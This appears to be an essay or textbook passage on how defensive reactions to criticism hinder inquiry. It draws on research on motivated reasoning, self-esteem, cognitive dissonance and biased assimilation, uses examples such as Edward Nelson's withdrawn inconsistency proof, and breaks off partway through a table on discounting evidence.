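# Defensive reactions to criticism and how they obstruct the search for truth

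## What a defensive reaction is, and how admitting a point differs from changing one's mind

A defensive reaction is a response to criticism that protects a person's views or self-image. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers who study science are interested in these reactions because criticism can correct an error only if someone acts on it.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher tells a seminar that her tutoring programme raises children's maths scores, because participants improved over the year. A colleague points out that families signed up by choice, and that children who signed up but never got off the waiting list improved about as much. The researcher replies that schools have neglected maths for decades and that teachers loved the programme. Both remarks may be true, but neither addresses the comparison with the waiting list, and the seminar moves on.

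### Defining the reaction by what it does

We can't tell from that story how the researcher felt. The question may have stung, or she may have misheard it. By our definition, her reply was a defensive reaction either way, because it shielded her claim from the objection.

A definition by function is also easier to apply, because outsiders can rarely establish a motive. *COMPare* analysed how researchers answered criticism of 58 misreported clinical trials. Some replies contained incorrect statements about what proper reporting of outcomes requires. The analysts labelled all of these only as "inaccurate", because they could not tell an honest misunderstanding from an attempt to deflect. They also saw a reason to doubt that the errors were deliberate, since a researcher who knew the rules and cared about reputation would be unlikely to want to publish an obvious error. Whatever the motive,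 the statements shielded the trial reports from the criticism.

The definition covers both justified and unjustified reactions. Some criticism is unfair, and fending it off can be the right thing to do. Even a careful rebuttal counts as defensive in this sense, since it protects the claim. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought it could make sense to hold out against an objection that looks sound, because a good answer may come to mind later. A defensive response is therefore a fault only when the criticism deserved a better one, as it did in the tutoring case.

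### Belief and acknowledgement come apart

The colleague might want the researcher to change her mind and to admit the point openly. Changing her mind is belief revision, a change in what she believes or in how confident she is. Admitting the point can take the form of an acknowledgement or a concession. If she says "that is a fair point about the waiting list, though I still think the programme works", she makes an acknowledgement, openly granting that the criticism has some force without giving up her view. If she says "then I should claim only that it may help", she makes a concession, openly weakening or withdrawing a claim because of the criticism.

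A person who is criticized may or may not change their mind, and may or may not admit the point, so there are four possible combinations. The mathematician Edward Nelson went through two of them in four days.

In September 2011 Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, leads to a contradiction. He used Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every consistent theory has a ceiling and cannot prove that any particular number's complexity exceeds it. In the comments on Baez's (2011) blog post *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, the mathematician Terence Tao objected that Nelson had used a single ceiling for many restricted versions of his theory. The ceiling depends on the theory, and a restricted version can need a higher one, because a program that checks its proofs must also store the restrictions. Nelson answered that nobody had defined the complexity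 of a theory. Tao explained the point in more detail. Nelson agreed with part of it but maintained that his argument proceeded differently.

At that stage Nelson had not conceded the point or, as far as his messages show, changed his mind. This was proper, since he was answering the objection and giving Tao something to answer in turn. Tao tried once more, and on 1 October Nelson replied, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong." He had now changed his mind and said so. In his notice to a mailing list, *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) thanked Tao and Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently, and withdrew the claim. He kept the doubt that had led him to look for a proof, adding that the consistency of arithmetic remained an open problem. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, remarks that many mathematicians may find this view bewildering.

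Others have withdrawn claims without a public dispute. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney wrote that she no longer believed her own findings on power posing, the idea that an expansive posture changes a person's feelings, behaviour and hormones. She cited small effects, a tiny sample and p-hacking, which means trying out analyses until one yields a statistically significant result. According to the Association for Psychological Science, her statement prompted the project behind *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021), which collects thirteen statements by researchers who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. Two of these researchers, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, had reported a link between women's testosterone and their taste in makeup. A colleague who wanted to use their open data for a workshop wrote to them with a concern about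 the main analysis. They looked into it for a couple of days, found that the key effect was no longer significant in a better model, and asked the journal to retract the article. American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) counts 41 retracted papers by 22 Nobel laureates, though a retraction alone does not show what the author now believes.

Silent revision seems to be much more common than public revision like Carney's. Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, and 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. The loss of confidence had become public in only 17 percent of the cases they described. These percentages are rough because the project recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the sample was not representative. Among those who had kept quiet, 68 percent said they did not feel sure enough, 46 percent said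 the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, 33 percent worried about hurting co-authors, and 24 percent worried about how others would see it. Fewer people cited reputation than the other three reasons, but people who are protecting their reputation may also be slow to say so in a survey.

Colleagues sometimes discourage researchers from admitting errors. *Opening the black box of article retractions*, a study of retractions that followed data-handling errors, includes researchers whose peers called them "self-saboteurs" for withdrawing their own work. One respondent now tells students never to admit an error.

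The remaining case is conceding a point without believing it, which happens fairly often in peer review. In *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline*, Bedeian (2004) drew on a survey of 173 lead authors from two management journals. Nearly a quarter admitted that, to placate a referee or editor, they had made changes they felt were incorrect. About two decades later, Frédérique Bordignon, who studies research integrity, found a similar share among chemists, 22 percent of whom said they had made such changes under pressure from reviewers.

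News coverage turned that figure into a story about scientists adding errors to their papers. A scientist objected to this reading in Denim and Tweed's *No, peer reviewers have not forced 22 percent of chemists to add ...* (2025), arguing that a change an author thinks incorrect may concern a statistical method or the design of a figure, where there is no clear right answer, and that sometimes the reviewer is right. That seems a fair correction, though the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne told Chemistry World that it was unlikely to explain every case. Whoever was right, the authors changed their text to agree with a criticism without changing their minds. The sociologist Erving Goffman (2019, in translation) described something similar in ordinary conversation, where people pay "temporary lip service" to judgements they do not share so that the encounter can go on.

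### Why the silent cases matter to other people

Suppose the tutoring researcher goes home, thinks about the waiting list and quietly leaves the programme out of her next grant application. Her own beliefs have improved, but a head teacher who attended the seminar heard only a confident claim, an objection and a confident reply. The head teacher can't tell that she has changed her mind, and may well buy the programme.

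Authors also know things that no reader can find out. One of the thirteen statements in the project by Rohrer and colleagues comes from Stefan Schmukle, who had reported that men's finger-length ratios correlated with a measure of how masculine they implicitly saw themselves. He had two versions of the psychological test and two ways of measuring fingers, which gave four possible correlations. Only one was significant, and he published it after persuading himself that it used the better measures. A reader who sees one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold assumes a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With four independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). Schmukle's measures overlapped, so his risk was somewhere between 5 and 19 percent, but only he knew about the other three correlations. He now thinks the result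 is very likely a false positive.

Bordignon's chemists mostly dealt with errors in private, by talking to colleagues or writing to the authors. She argues that this leaves the flawed paper in place to mislead anyone outside the conversation, including researchers who may start experiments that are bound to fail. The sociologist David Peterson disagrees. He told Chemistry World that scientists also get information from colleagues and other sources beyond the published record, and that they can recognize a paper as a dead end when it makes big claims but draws few citations. Peterson may be right about obscure papers, but a low citation count can't identify a flawed paper that people keep citing. One of the articles in the loss-of-confidence project, by Simine Vazire, had about 740 citations. She disclosed that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had picked the most striking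 results.

### What people are trying to do when they reason

People may hide that they see the force of an objection, or fail to see it at all, partly because of their goals when they reason. The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to get the matter right and uses the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion and uses the methods most likely to lead there. Directional reasoners cannot believe just anything, because they still need a justification that looks reasonable to them. Motivated reasoning therefore usually feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it.

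When the topic is a criticism, the directional goal commonly comes from self-threat or a concern for face. Self-threat is information that calls into question a person's sense of being competent, good or worthy. The waiting list raises a doubt about a programme, but the researcher may take it as a doubt about her competence, and the doubt tends to trouble her more when it touches an identity she cares about. Face is the favourable public image that a person claims in an interaction and can lose in it. It needs an audience, if only an imagined one, whereas self-threat can arise when she reads an email alone in her office. Either can lead to motivated non-acknowledgement, in which a person withholds acknowledgement, or avoids finding out whether it is due, because giving it would be too damaging.

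### How far a sound objection should move anyone

To say that somebody gave a criticism too little weight, one needs some idea of the right weight. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for changing one's confidence in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the tutoring researcher begins 80 percent confident that her programme works, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the waiting-list result is four times as likely if the programme does nothing as if it works. The list was short, so the result could be a fluke. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter. Multiplying her original odds by it gives 1 to 1, so her confidence should drop to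 50 percent.

The same evidence would take someone who started at 95 percent, perhaps because of several earlier trials, down to about 83 percent (from odds of 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1). This person can accept the objection in full and still think that the programme probably works. A critic who demands a retraction because of that one result is asking for too much. But a defender who says "this doesn't refute me", though correct, may still be dodging the objection, because an honest reply would include the drop from 95 to 83. Small drops also add up. A second, independent objection of the same strength would take the first researcher from 50 percent to 20, but if she dismisses each objection in turn as not decisive, she will never change her estimate.

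People sometimes reason this way in public. In the forum thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one commenter reconsidered because of the announcement and settled on a probability of about 0.995 that arithmetic is consistent, close to their earlier estimate.

The rule is less useful than it looks for judging whether someone has changed her mind enough, because nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a remark in a seminar. If the researcher sincerely thinks the waiting-list result is only one and a half times as likely on the colleague's view as on her own, she should end up near 73 percent. A directional goal can bias her at this step by nudging her estimate of the ratio towards 1. The rule also applies only to what she believes, so she could make the full correction to 50 percent and never mention it.

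In Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates tells the orator Gorgias before they continue that he is as glad to be refuted when he says something untrue as he is to refute someone else. He considers being refuted the greater benefit, because he thinks a false opinion on the matters they are discussing is the worst evil a man can suffer, and that it is better to be rid of this evil oneself than to rid someone else of it. He offers to drop the conversation if Gorgias does not feel the same way.

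Gorgias says that he is. Then he wonders aloud whether they should think of the audience, who have already sat through one long performance and may have other things to do. The audience applauds for more. Gorgias agrees to continue, saying it would be shameful to refuse after he had challenged everybody to ask him questions.

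## Why criticism of an idea can feel like a threat to the person

The tutoring researcher could have heard the question as being only about the waiting list. To hear it as a self-threat, she has to add several inferences. She reasons that her claim is wrong, so she made a mistake; that a competent researcher would not have made it, so she is not competent; and that she is therefore worth less than she thought.

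Her colleague only raised a doubt about the claim, and none of the later steps follows from that doubt. A careful study can go wrong through bad luck, good researchers sometimes make bad mistakes, and someone can be hopeless at evaluating programmes without being worth any less as a person. The inference is tempting because a mistake is still a little evidence about ability. Cardiff University's *Public Debates* (2019), a blog post on arguing in public, says that anyone who states a view in public exposes their intelligence to criticism along with the view.

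### What makes the inference likelier

People make this inference more easily when the mistake is in an area they are proud of. *The Ego's Bodyguard* (Heine, Schmukle and Dufner, 2025) tested this with 1,744 adults in Germany. Participants rated their own social sensitivity, among other traits, and then took a test of judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The researchers gave them made-up results, telling some, chosen at random, that they had done better than only 20 percent of a comparison group and the rest that they had done better than 80 percent.

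People who got the bad result rated the test as less valid than people who got the good one, by a large margin of 0.84 standard deviations. Both groups had also rated the test beforehand, after seeing one sample question. From those first ratings, the bad-result group's fell by 0.89 standard deviations, while the good-result group's rose by only 0.12. People who had considered themselves socially sensitive were especially likely to turn against the test. *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Heine's example of a "creative" person whose creativity is criticized.

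Some of this doubt was reasonable. A woman with good grounds to think she reads people well should be suspicious of a 20-question test that puts her near the bottom, just as one bad result should not make someone give up on a tutoring programme that did well in several earlier trials. Her suspicion would also have been correct, since the score was fake. But her grounds for confidence can't explain why people with bad results also rated social sensitivity itself as less important, which looks much more like self-protection.

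Criticism also hurts more when someone's self-worth depends on being right. Psychologists call self-esteem contingent when it depends on meeting some standard. *Secure Versus Fragile High Self-Esteem and Verbal Defensiveness* (Lakey, 2005) reviews several studies of contingent self-esteem. In one, final-year university students learned that graduate schools had rejected them, and those who had based their self-worth on academic success reported lower overall self-esteem. Such people already judge their worth by their competence before anyone raises an objection.

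The critic's wording can also shift an objection from the study ("You haven't compared them with the waiting list") to the researcher ("you should have known better"). Medical Xpress' *Why people become defensive and how to address it* (2020) describes research at Flinders University in which people who had done something wrong denied responsibility, shifted blame and played down the harm more when they felt stigmatised or rejected. These were moral failings rather than mistaken claims, so the result may not apply to a seminar. It seems most likely to apply when the critic implies carelessness or dishonesty, because the objection is then partly moral.

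### Shame over what can and can't be repaired

How threatening criticism feels depends largely on whether the researcher thinks she could do better next time. The psychologist Carol Dweck distinguishes people who see an ability as fixed from people who think they can improve it. Someone who sees her ability as fixed tends to want to show that she has it, so she sees a mistake as evidence of a weakness she can't change. Someone who thinks she can improve has more reason to find out what went wrong. In studies of children facing hard problems, Dweck and Ellen Leggett described some who took their difficulties "as indicative of low ability, and as insurmountable" and saw further effort as futile.

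The Cardiff University post connects this to two kinds of shame, drawing on the psychologists Nicolay Gausel and Colin Wayne Leach. Shame over a defect that a person believes she cannot fix brings a feeling of inferiority, and she is likely to respond by defending herself. Shame over a failure that she thinks she can repair is less distressing and can move her to put things right. On this view, a researcher who thinks "I'm no good at statistics" has a reason to avoid the waiting list, while one who thinks "I botched that comparison" has a reason to look at it.

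This suggests that shame by itself need not make people defensive. But Dweck and Leggett observed children failing at intellectual tasks, so the post's extension of their findings to adults defending opinions is a conjecture. People can also believe that one ability is fixed and another can be improved, so someone's view of intelligence in general may not predict how she will react to a question about her statistics.

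### Inconsistency or damaged worth

Psychologists have two main theories of where the discomfort comes from. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, it comes from inconsistency. The researcher thinks that her programme works, but she now also thinks that children without it did about as well. The conflict between these thoughts feels unpleasant, so she looks for a way to resolve it. She could give up the claim, or she could decide that the waiting list was unusual or that the comparison hardly matters.

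According to Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and a contradiction hurts when it damages that picture. Sherman and Cohen (2002), in *Accepting Threatening Information*, use the theory to explain why people resist evidence against long-held beliefs. In their view, defensive biases help people keep up their self-worth but make them slower to change.

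The theories would be hard to tell apart in the seminar, because the objection both contradicts the researcher's claim and reflects badly on her. They make different predictions if she spends ten minutes writing about her friendships before she answers. Dissonance theory in its original form gives no reason for her discomfort to fade, because the writing does not reconcile her claim with the waiting list. Steele's theory predicts that her discomfort will fade, because she has restored her sense of worth from another source. Researchers have since used this prediction to design self-affirmation exercises, which they have tried as a remedy for defensiveness.

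The theories can also differ on who should be most defensive. The psychologist Elliot Aronson revised dissonance theory to describe a clash between what people do and how they see themselves. In his version, a confident researcher should suffer more from a blunder than one who already thinks poorly of herself, because the blunder contradicts more of what she believes about herself. Steele's theory suggests the opposite, because a confident person has more good things to remind herself of.

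In 1983 Steele and Thomas Liu tested the prediction about relief with induced compliance, a standard dissonance experiment in which people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. People who feel free to refuse have no excuse for contradicting themselves, so they should reduce their discomfort by moving their opinion towards the essay. People who are told to write it can blame the experimenter and keep their opinion. Steele and Liu reported that affirming an important value reduced the shift, even though the contradiction remained.

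### A large replication

Later work has cast doubt on the basic effect on which that test relied. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The 1983 study they used as a model had only ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for social psychology.

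In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee needed arguments for it. The experimenter told one group to write the arguments. A second group got the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse and had them sign a form. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies that a committee might look into. Most participants had given their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much their opinions changed.

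| Average | Free to refuse, argued for the rise | Told to argue for the rise | Free to refuse, wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

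The reminder clearly made students in the second group feel much freer to decline, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The gap between the two groups who argued for the rise was −0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect of choice is unlikely. Arguing for the rise did affect opinions, since students who did so freely ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about something else.

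That second result could support Festinger's original idea, since students who contradicted themselves felt more conflicted and changed their opinions more. But they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Among students who chose to argue for the rise, those who felt more conflicted supported it less afterwards. One might expect the reverse if people changed their minds to relieve the conflict, but the students most opposed to the rise probably also felt most conflicted about arguing for it, so the discomfort doesn't show which explanation is right. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to settle what role feelings play. In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers et al. (2024) add that studies throughout the dissonance literature tend to have too few participants.

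Nobody in these laboratories told the students that they were wrong, so the replication does not show that people feel no dissonance when someone refutes them. But it weakens the evidence for choosing between the theories, because Steele and Liu used the same procedure, with only about 20 people in each group. If feeling free to refuse makes no difference to opinions, it is unclear what their affirmation exercise was reducing. Steele could still be right about why criticism hurts, but that experiment is weak evidence for his explanation.

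### Does insecurity lie behind defensiveness?

The psychologist Michael Kernis had a more careful version of the common idea that people who can't take criticism are insecure underneath. He thought high self-esteem could be secure or fragile, and that fragile self-esteem had recognisable signs: it changes from day to day, depends on meeting standards, or coexists with an unconscious, less favourable view of oneself.

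Kernis, Chad Lakey and Whitney Heppner published a test of this in 2008. Lakey's thesis describes what appears to be the same study, with 101 students, 89 of them women. The students completed a standard self-esteem questionnaire and another on how much their self-worth depended on meeting standards. They also rated how much they liked each letter of the alphabet, because people with a good unconscious view of themselves are supposed to like their own initials. Up to eight times over the following week, they reported how they felt about themselves at that moment, which measured how much their self-esteem fluctuated.

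Each student then had an interview that followed the method in *Defensive Verbal Behavior Assessment*, by Feldman Barrett, Williams and Fong. Fifteen of the questions were mildly to moderately unpleasant, such as a request to describe a time they had broken the rules. Trained raters scored each answer from 0, for a student who openly accepted what had happened, to 3, for one who showed little awareness of it and explained it away. The average score was 1.51.

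Fluctuating self-esteem strongly predicted defensiveness. A student one standard deviation higher in fluctuation scored about 0.63 standard deviations higher in defensiveness. Among students with high self-esteem, the predicted defensiveness score was 1.98 for those whose self-esteem fluctuated and 1.17 for those whose self-esteem was steady. Among students with low self-esteem, the scores were 1.76 and 1.28. The gap was larger for students with high self-esteem, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

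The results for contingent self-esteem fit the theory less well. As Kernis expected, students with high self-esteem were more defensive if it depended on meeting standards (1.66) than if it did not (1.28). But students with low self-esteem that did not depend on standards scored highest, at 1.71. Lakey nevertheless concludes that people with fragile high self-esteem are consistently more defensive than people with low self-esteem. Kernis was more modest in an interview for Williams's *When high self-esteem turns sour*, contrasting people whose high self-esteem is secure with everyone else.

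The letter ratings showed the expected pattern among students with high self-esteem, who scored 1.79 if they didn't much like their own initials and 1.14 if they did. All of these results come from about a hundred students, mostly women, at one university, who were describing embarrassing episodes in their own lives rather than defending ideas.

Other studies give the theory partial support. *Pain of Threatened Self* describes work by Seery and colleagues, who measured people's bodily reactions to failure. People with unstable high self-esteem reacted as if to a threat, while those with stable high self-esteem reacted as if to a challenge. Heppner (2009), in *Modeling Differential Responses to Chronic and Situational Ego Threat*, tested whether people with fragile self-esteem are on the alert for threats, and found signs of this for only one of her markers of fragility, contingent self-esteem.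 A review, *Self-concept clarity*, links a clear picture of oneself to steadier self-esteem and less defensiveness, but notes that the direction of causation has not been established.

The German experiment is harder to reconcile with the popular idea. Heine and colleagues found that people with high self-esteem were more likely to reject the bad result, which is closer to what one would expect from Aronson's version of dissonance theory than from Steele's. Kernis could answer that the people with fragile self-esteem may have produced the effect, but the study can't show this because it measured how high self-esteem was and not how secure it was.

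People with low self-esteem may also defend themselves in ways that are easier to miss. Park (2010) expects them to respond to a self-threat by avoiding it, for example by no longer attending a seminar, so others may never hear them sound defensive. Or they may believe the criticism because it fits what they already think of themselves. Hart (2014), reviewing research on psychological defence, finds contradictory results and many theories that make nearly the same predictions. Unsteady self-esteem plausibly contributes to defensiveness, but a defensive answer doesn't give a critic good grounds for concluding that the other person is insecure.

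### Arrogance and timidity

In *Reducing Arrogance in Public Debate*, the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini (2018) builds on the psychology of fragile self-esteem to describe arrogance as a positive but defensive attitude to oneself. Arrogant speakers think well of themselves, and much of their behaviour serves to protect that opinion. Cardiff University's *Reducing arrogance in debate*, which describes a project that drew on Tanesini's ideas, suggests that such people see many situations as threatening and respond by getting angry and shouting others down. They also tend to interrupt others without encouraging them, according to the University of Connecticut's *Addressing a culture of disrespect*.

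On this account, speakers and hearers in a debate have obligations to each other. An arrogant person who won't explain herself or listen is failing to meet them, so the harm goes beyond bad manners.

Other people respond to a poor opinion of themselves by giving way. In *Intellectual Servility and Timidity* (2018), Tanesini describes servility as a form of damaged self-esteem that often results from humiliation. The servile person tries to fit in by ingratiating herself with others. She might agree at once that the waiting list ruins the study, whether or not it does, much as some of Bedeian's management scholars placated a referee by making changes they thought were wrong. The timid person lacks a proper concern for other people's esteem. If she keeps her claim to herself, nobody can refute it, correct it or learn from it.

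This makes it risky to judge how open people are by how readily they give in. Tanesini (2019) argues that people decide how much to trust their own thinking partly by how vulnerable to threats they feel. Arrogant people trust themselves too much, and servile and timid people too little. She thinks only secure self-esteem supports the right amount of trust. In *Caring for esteem and intellectual reputation* (2018), she also argues that wanting a good intellectual reputation can be a virtue, and that communities benefit from esteeming people for their intellectual qualities.

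Tanesini's account explains why a bully and a yes-man might both be protecting something, but its psychological part needs better evidence. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (2023) looked for a link between defensive self-esteem and lower humility in group discussions and found no sign of one.

### What intellectual humility scales ask

Psychologists usually measure intellectual humility by asking people about themselves. On the General Intellectual Humility Scale, people rate how well six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", describe them. The Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale has 22 statements and covers more, including respect for other people's views and willingness to revise one's own. One of its four parts, called independence of intellect and ego, measures whether people can hear their ideas challenged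 without taking it as a personal attack.

*Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar dimension, from corrigibility to fragility, which covers how people react emotionally when someone challenges their knowledge or ability. A person who gets angry or upset at being corrected would count as fragile. The scale separates this from concern for one's intellectual reputation, so a researcher could care a great deal about looking clever and still take corrections calmly.

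People who score higher on intellectual humility scales describe themselves as better behaved in conflicts. In *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) asked students how often, in conflicts with a particular friend or relative, they did constructive things, such as finding out what mattered most to the other person, and destructive things, such as speaking disrespectfully. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the general scale reported constructive behaviour 0.36 standard deviations higher, but destructive behaviour only 0.11 lower. For the comprehensive scale, the figures were 0.32 and 0.25. A second study, of local government finance workers, found a similar pattern in conflicts at work, although there the general scale did not reliably predict destructive behaviour.

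These are small to medium relationships, and humility explained at most about 15 percent of the differences between people. Among the students, neither humility scale predicted whether they reported going silent or changing the subject because open conflict made them uncomfortable. Finance workers who scored higher on the comprehensive scale did report less of this, so the evidence is mixed on whether humble people are less likely to avoid conflict in these ways.

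A larger problem is that the same people rated both their humility and their conduct, and anyone who likes to look reasonable will give flattering answers to both. Koetke and colleagues tried to correct for this with five questions meant to detect people who claim to be implausibly virtuous. Most of the associations remained after this correction, but the students' answers to the five questions were not very consistent with one another, so the check is weak. Alfano and colleagues point out the paradox that somebody who calls herself humble probably isn't. They tried to avoid wording that would trigger it, and they also had people who knew the participants rate them. These ratings agreed adequately with the participants' own.

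The German experiment shows that people's descriptions of themselves can differ greatly from how they react to criticism. Heine and colleagues measured the combative side of narcissism with a scale that included the statement "I often get annoyed when I am criticized", but high scorers were not consistently more likely to reject the bad result. The researchers also asked people how much they wanted to know their own strengths and weaknesses. They had predicted that those who wanted this most would accept the result more readily, but those people were more likely to say that the test was no good.

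## How people judge arguments they do not want to accept

The people in the German experiment who turned against the test had found a respectable reason to ignore a bad score, and the tutoring researcher could do the same. She could say that the waiting list was too short for a useful comparison, or that the families on it had hired private tutors. She might accept these excuses for her own programme but reject them if a rival offered them for another.

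### Building a case that looks reasonable

In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda argues that people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules, and may combine these into a new theory. Their wish biases the search, but they don't realise that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally respectable case for the opposite view. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from two other psychologists.

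Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong looked for signs that people search their memories for evidence that they have desirable traits. They led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was. When asked for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were, students who had heard good things about introversion were more likely to recall an introverted memory first. In another study, students led to favor introversion also recalled such memories faster. But extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to see as desirable.

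People judge research in a similar way. Sherman and Kunda had people read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, which was bad news for heavy coffee drinkers, and others read that it held the disease back, which was bad news for people who drank little coffee. Those who got bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and gave lower ratings to particular features, such as the sample size and even the institution's prestige. They could still tell the strong features from the weak ones, but they rated the strong ones lower than other readers did.

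On this account, a criticism is easiest to dismiss when it has a visible weakness. The researcher can object that the waiting list was short. If a lottery had decided which of several hundred children got tutoring, she would have much less to object to, and Kunda would expect her to accept the criticism more often.

### Where people look, and when they stop

People can protect a view by choosing what to read, by examining opposing arguments more closely, or by ending their inquiry when it suits them. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied the first two in experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The topics were gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose arguments from a board that showed only the organisation that had supplied each one. In another, they read arguments from both sides, rated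 their strength and wrote down their thoughts.

The researchers asked the students to be even-handed, but the students tended to pick arguments from sources on their own side and rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to argue against them. Their attitudes became more extreme, especially if they knew a lot about politics or started with strong views.

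Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that people scrutinize an argument more when it conflicts with their beliefs because they search their memory for material that would undermine it. This search takes time, and because people are looking for faults, most of what they find counts against the argument. Consistent with this, their participants took longer over arguments they disagreed with, came up with more refutations of them and judged them to be weaker.

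All of those refutations could be sound. The tutoring researcher may be right that twelve children on a waiting list are too few to settle anything. Her mistake would be not asking how many children were in the group that first convinced her. One-sided scrutiny is hard to spot during an argument because checking her objections one by one would turn up nothing wrong.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of their work. Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited for it to change colour. Some had learned that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would do so if they were ill. It was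 ordinary paper and never changed, which was bad news for the first group and good news for the second.

People who got bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished. They were also more likely to test themselves again, thought of more things in their recent lives that could have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him. Decision Science News reports that participants who liked him kept turning cards in the hope of something better, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

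People who stop looking for evidence once they find what they want can be badly misled, even when each piece of evidence is honestly gathered. Suppose tutoring has no effect, but a small pilot study still has an even chance of looking encouraging. A researcher who repeats the pilot until one looks encouraging has a 7 in 8 chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting that result within three attempts.

Some of this doubt was reasonable, as it was with the bad scores in the German experiment, because most students are healthy and know it. Kunda made the same point about similar enzyme tests.

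### The death penalty experiment

In 1979, in the best-known experiment on the subject, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half supporters and half opponents. Both groups read the same evidence, which described two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time while the other compared different states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

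The students first saw a card with only a study's result and reported how much it had changed their attitude. They then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the replies to them. Finally, they rated the study and reported on their attitude again. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. In the table, positive changes are towards supporting the death penalty.

| Average | Supporters | Opponents |
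|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change after the result "it deters" | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Reported change after the result "it does not" | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after details of the "deters" study | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after details of the "does not" study | +0.7 | −0.8 |

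Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done, although opponents weren't impressed by either. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. When students had seen only a study's results, both sides moved towards its finding, but they moved further when they agreed with it. After reading the details and criticisms, each side reported moving towards its own position, even when the study contradicted it. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable, and opponents 1.7 points less. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence pushes people further apart.

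Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, with larger reported changes. They still reject the conclusion about attitudes, for two reasons. Everybody in the original experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group. The students also had to estimate how much their own attitudes had changed, and people asked this about a study that contradicts their view may just restate which side they are on. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after has found polarization.

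Their own larger experiment randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty. People moved towards the evidence they received, whichever side they started on. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a 2019 book draft, Coppock generalises this into the hypothesis that supporters and opponents move in the same direction when they receive information, so the distance between them stays much the same.

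### A simple model of discounting

The rule for updating odds can be adapted to describe someone who gives unwelcome evidence too little weight:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^w

The evidence counts in full when *w* = 1 and not at all when *w* = 0. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *w* for researchers in seminars.

The tutoring researcher began 80 percent confident, or 4 to 1, and the waiting list had a likelihood ratio of one quarter. If *w* is one half, she replaces that ratio with its square root, one half, so her odds fall to 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The table shows what happens if she then meets further independent criticisms of the same strength.

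| Criticisms so far | Confidence with full weight | Confidence with *w* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 50% | 67% |
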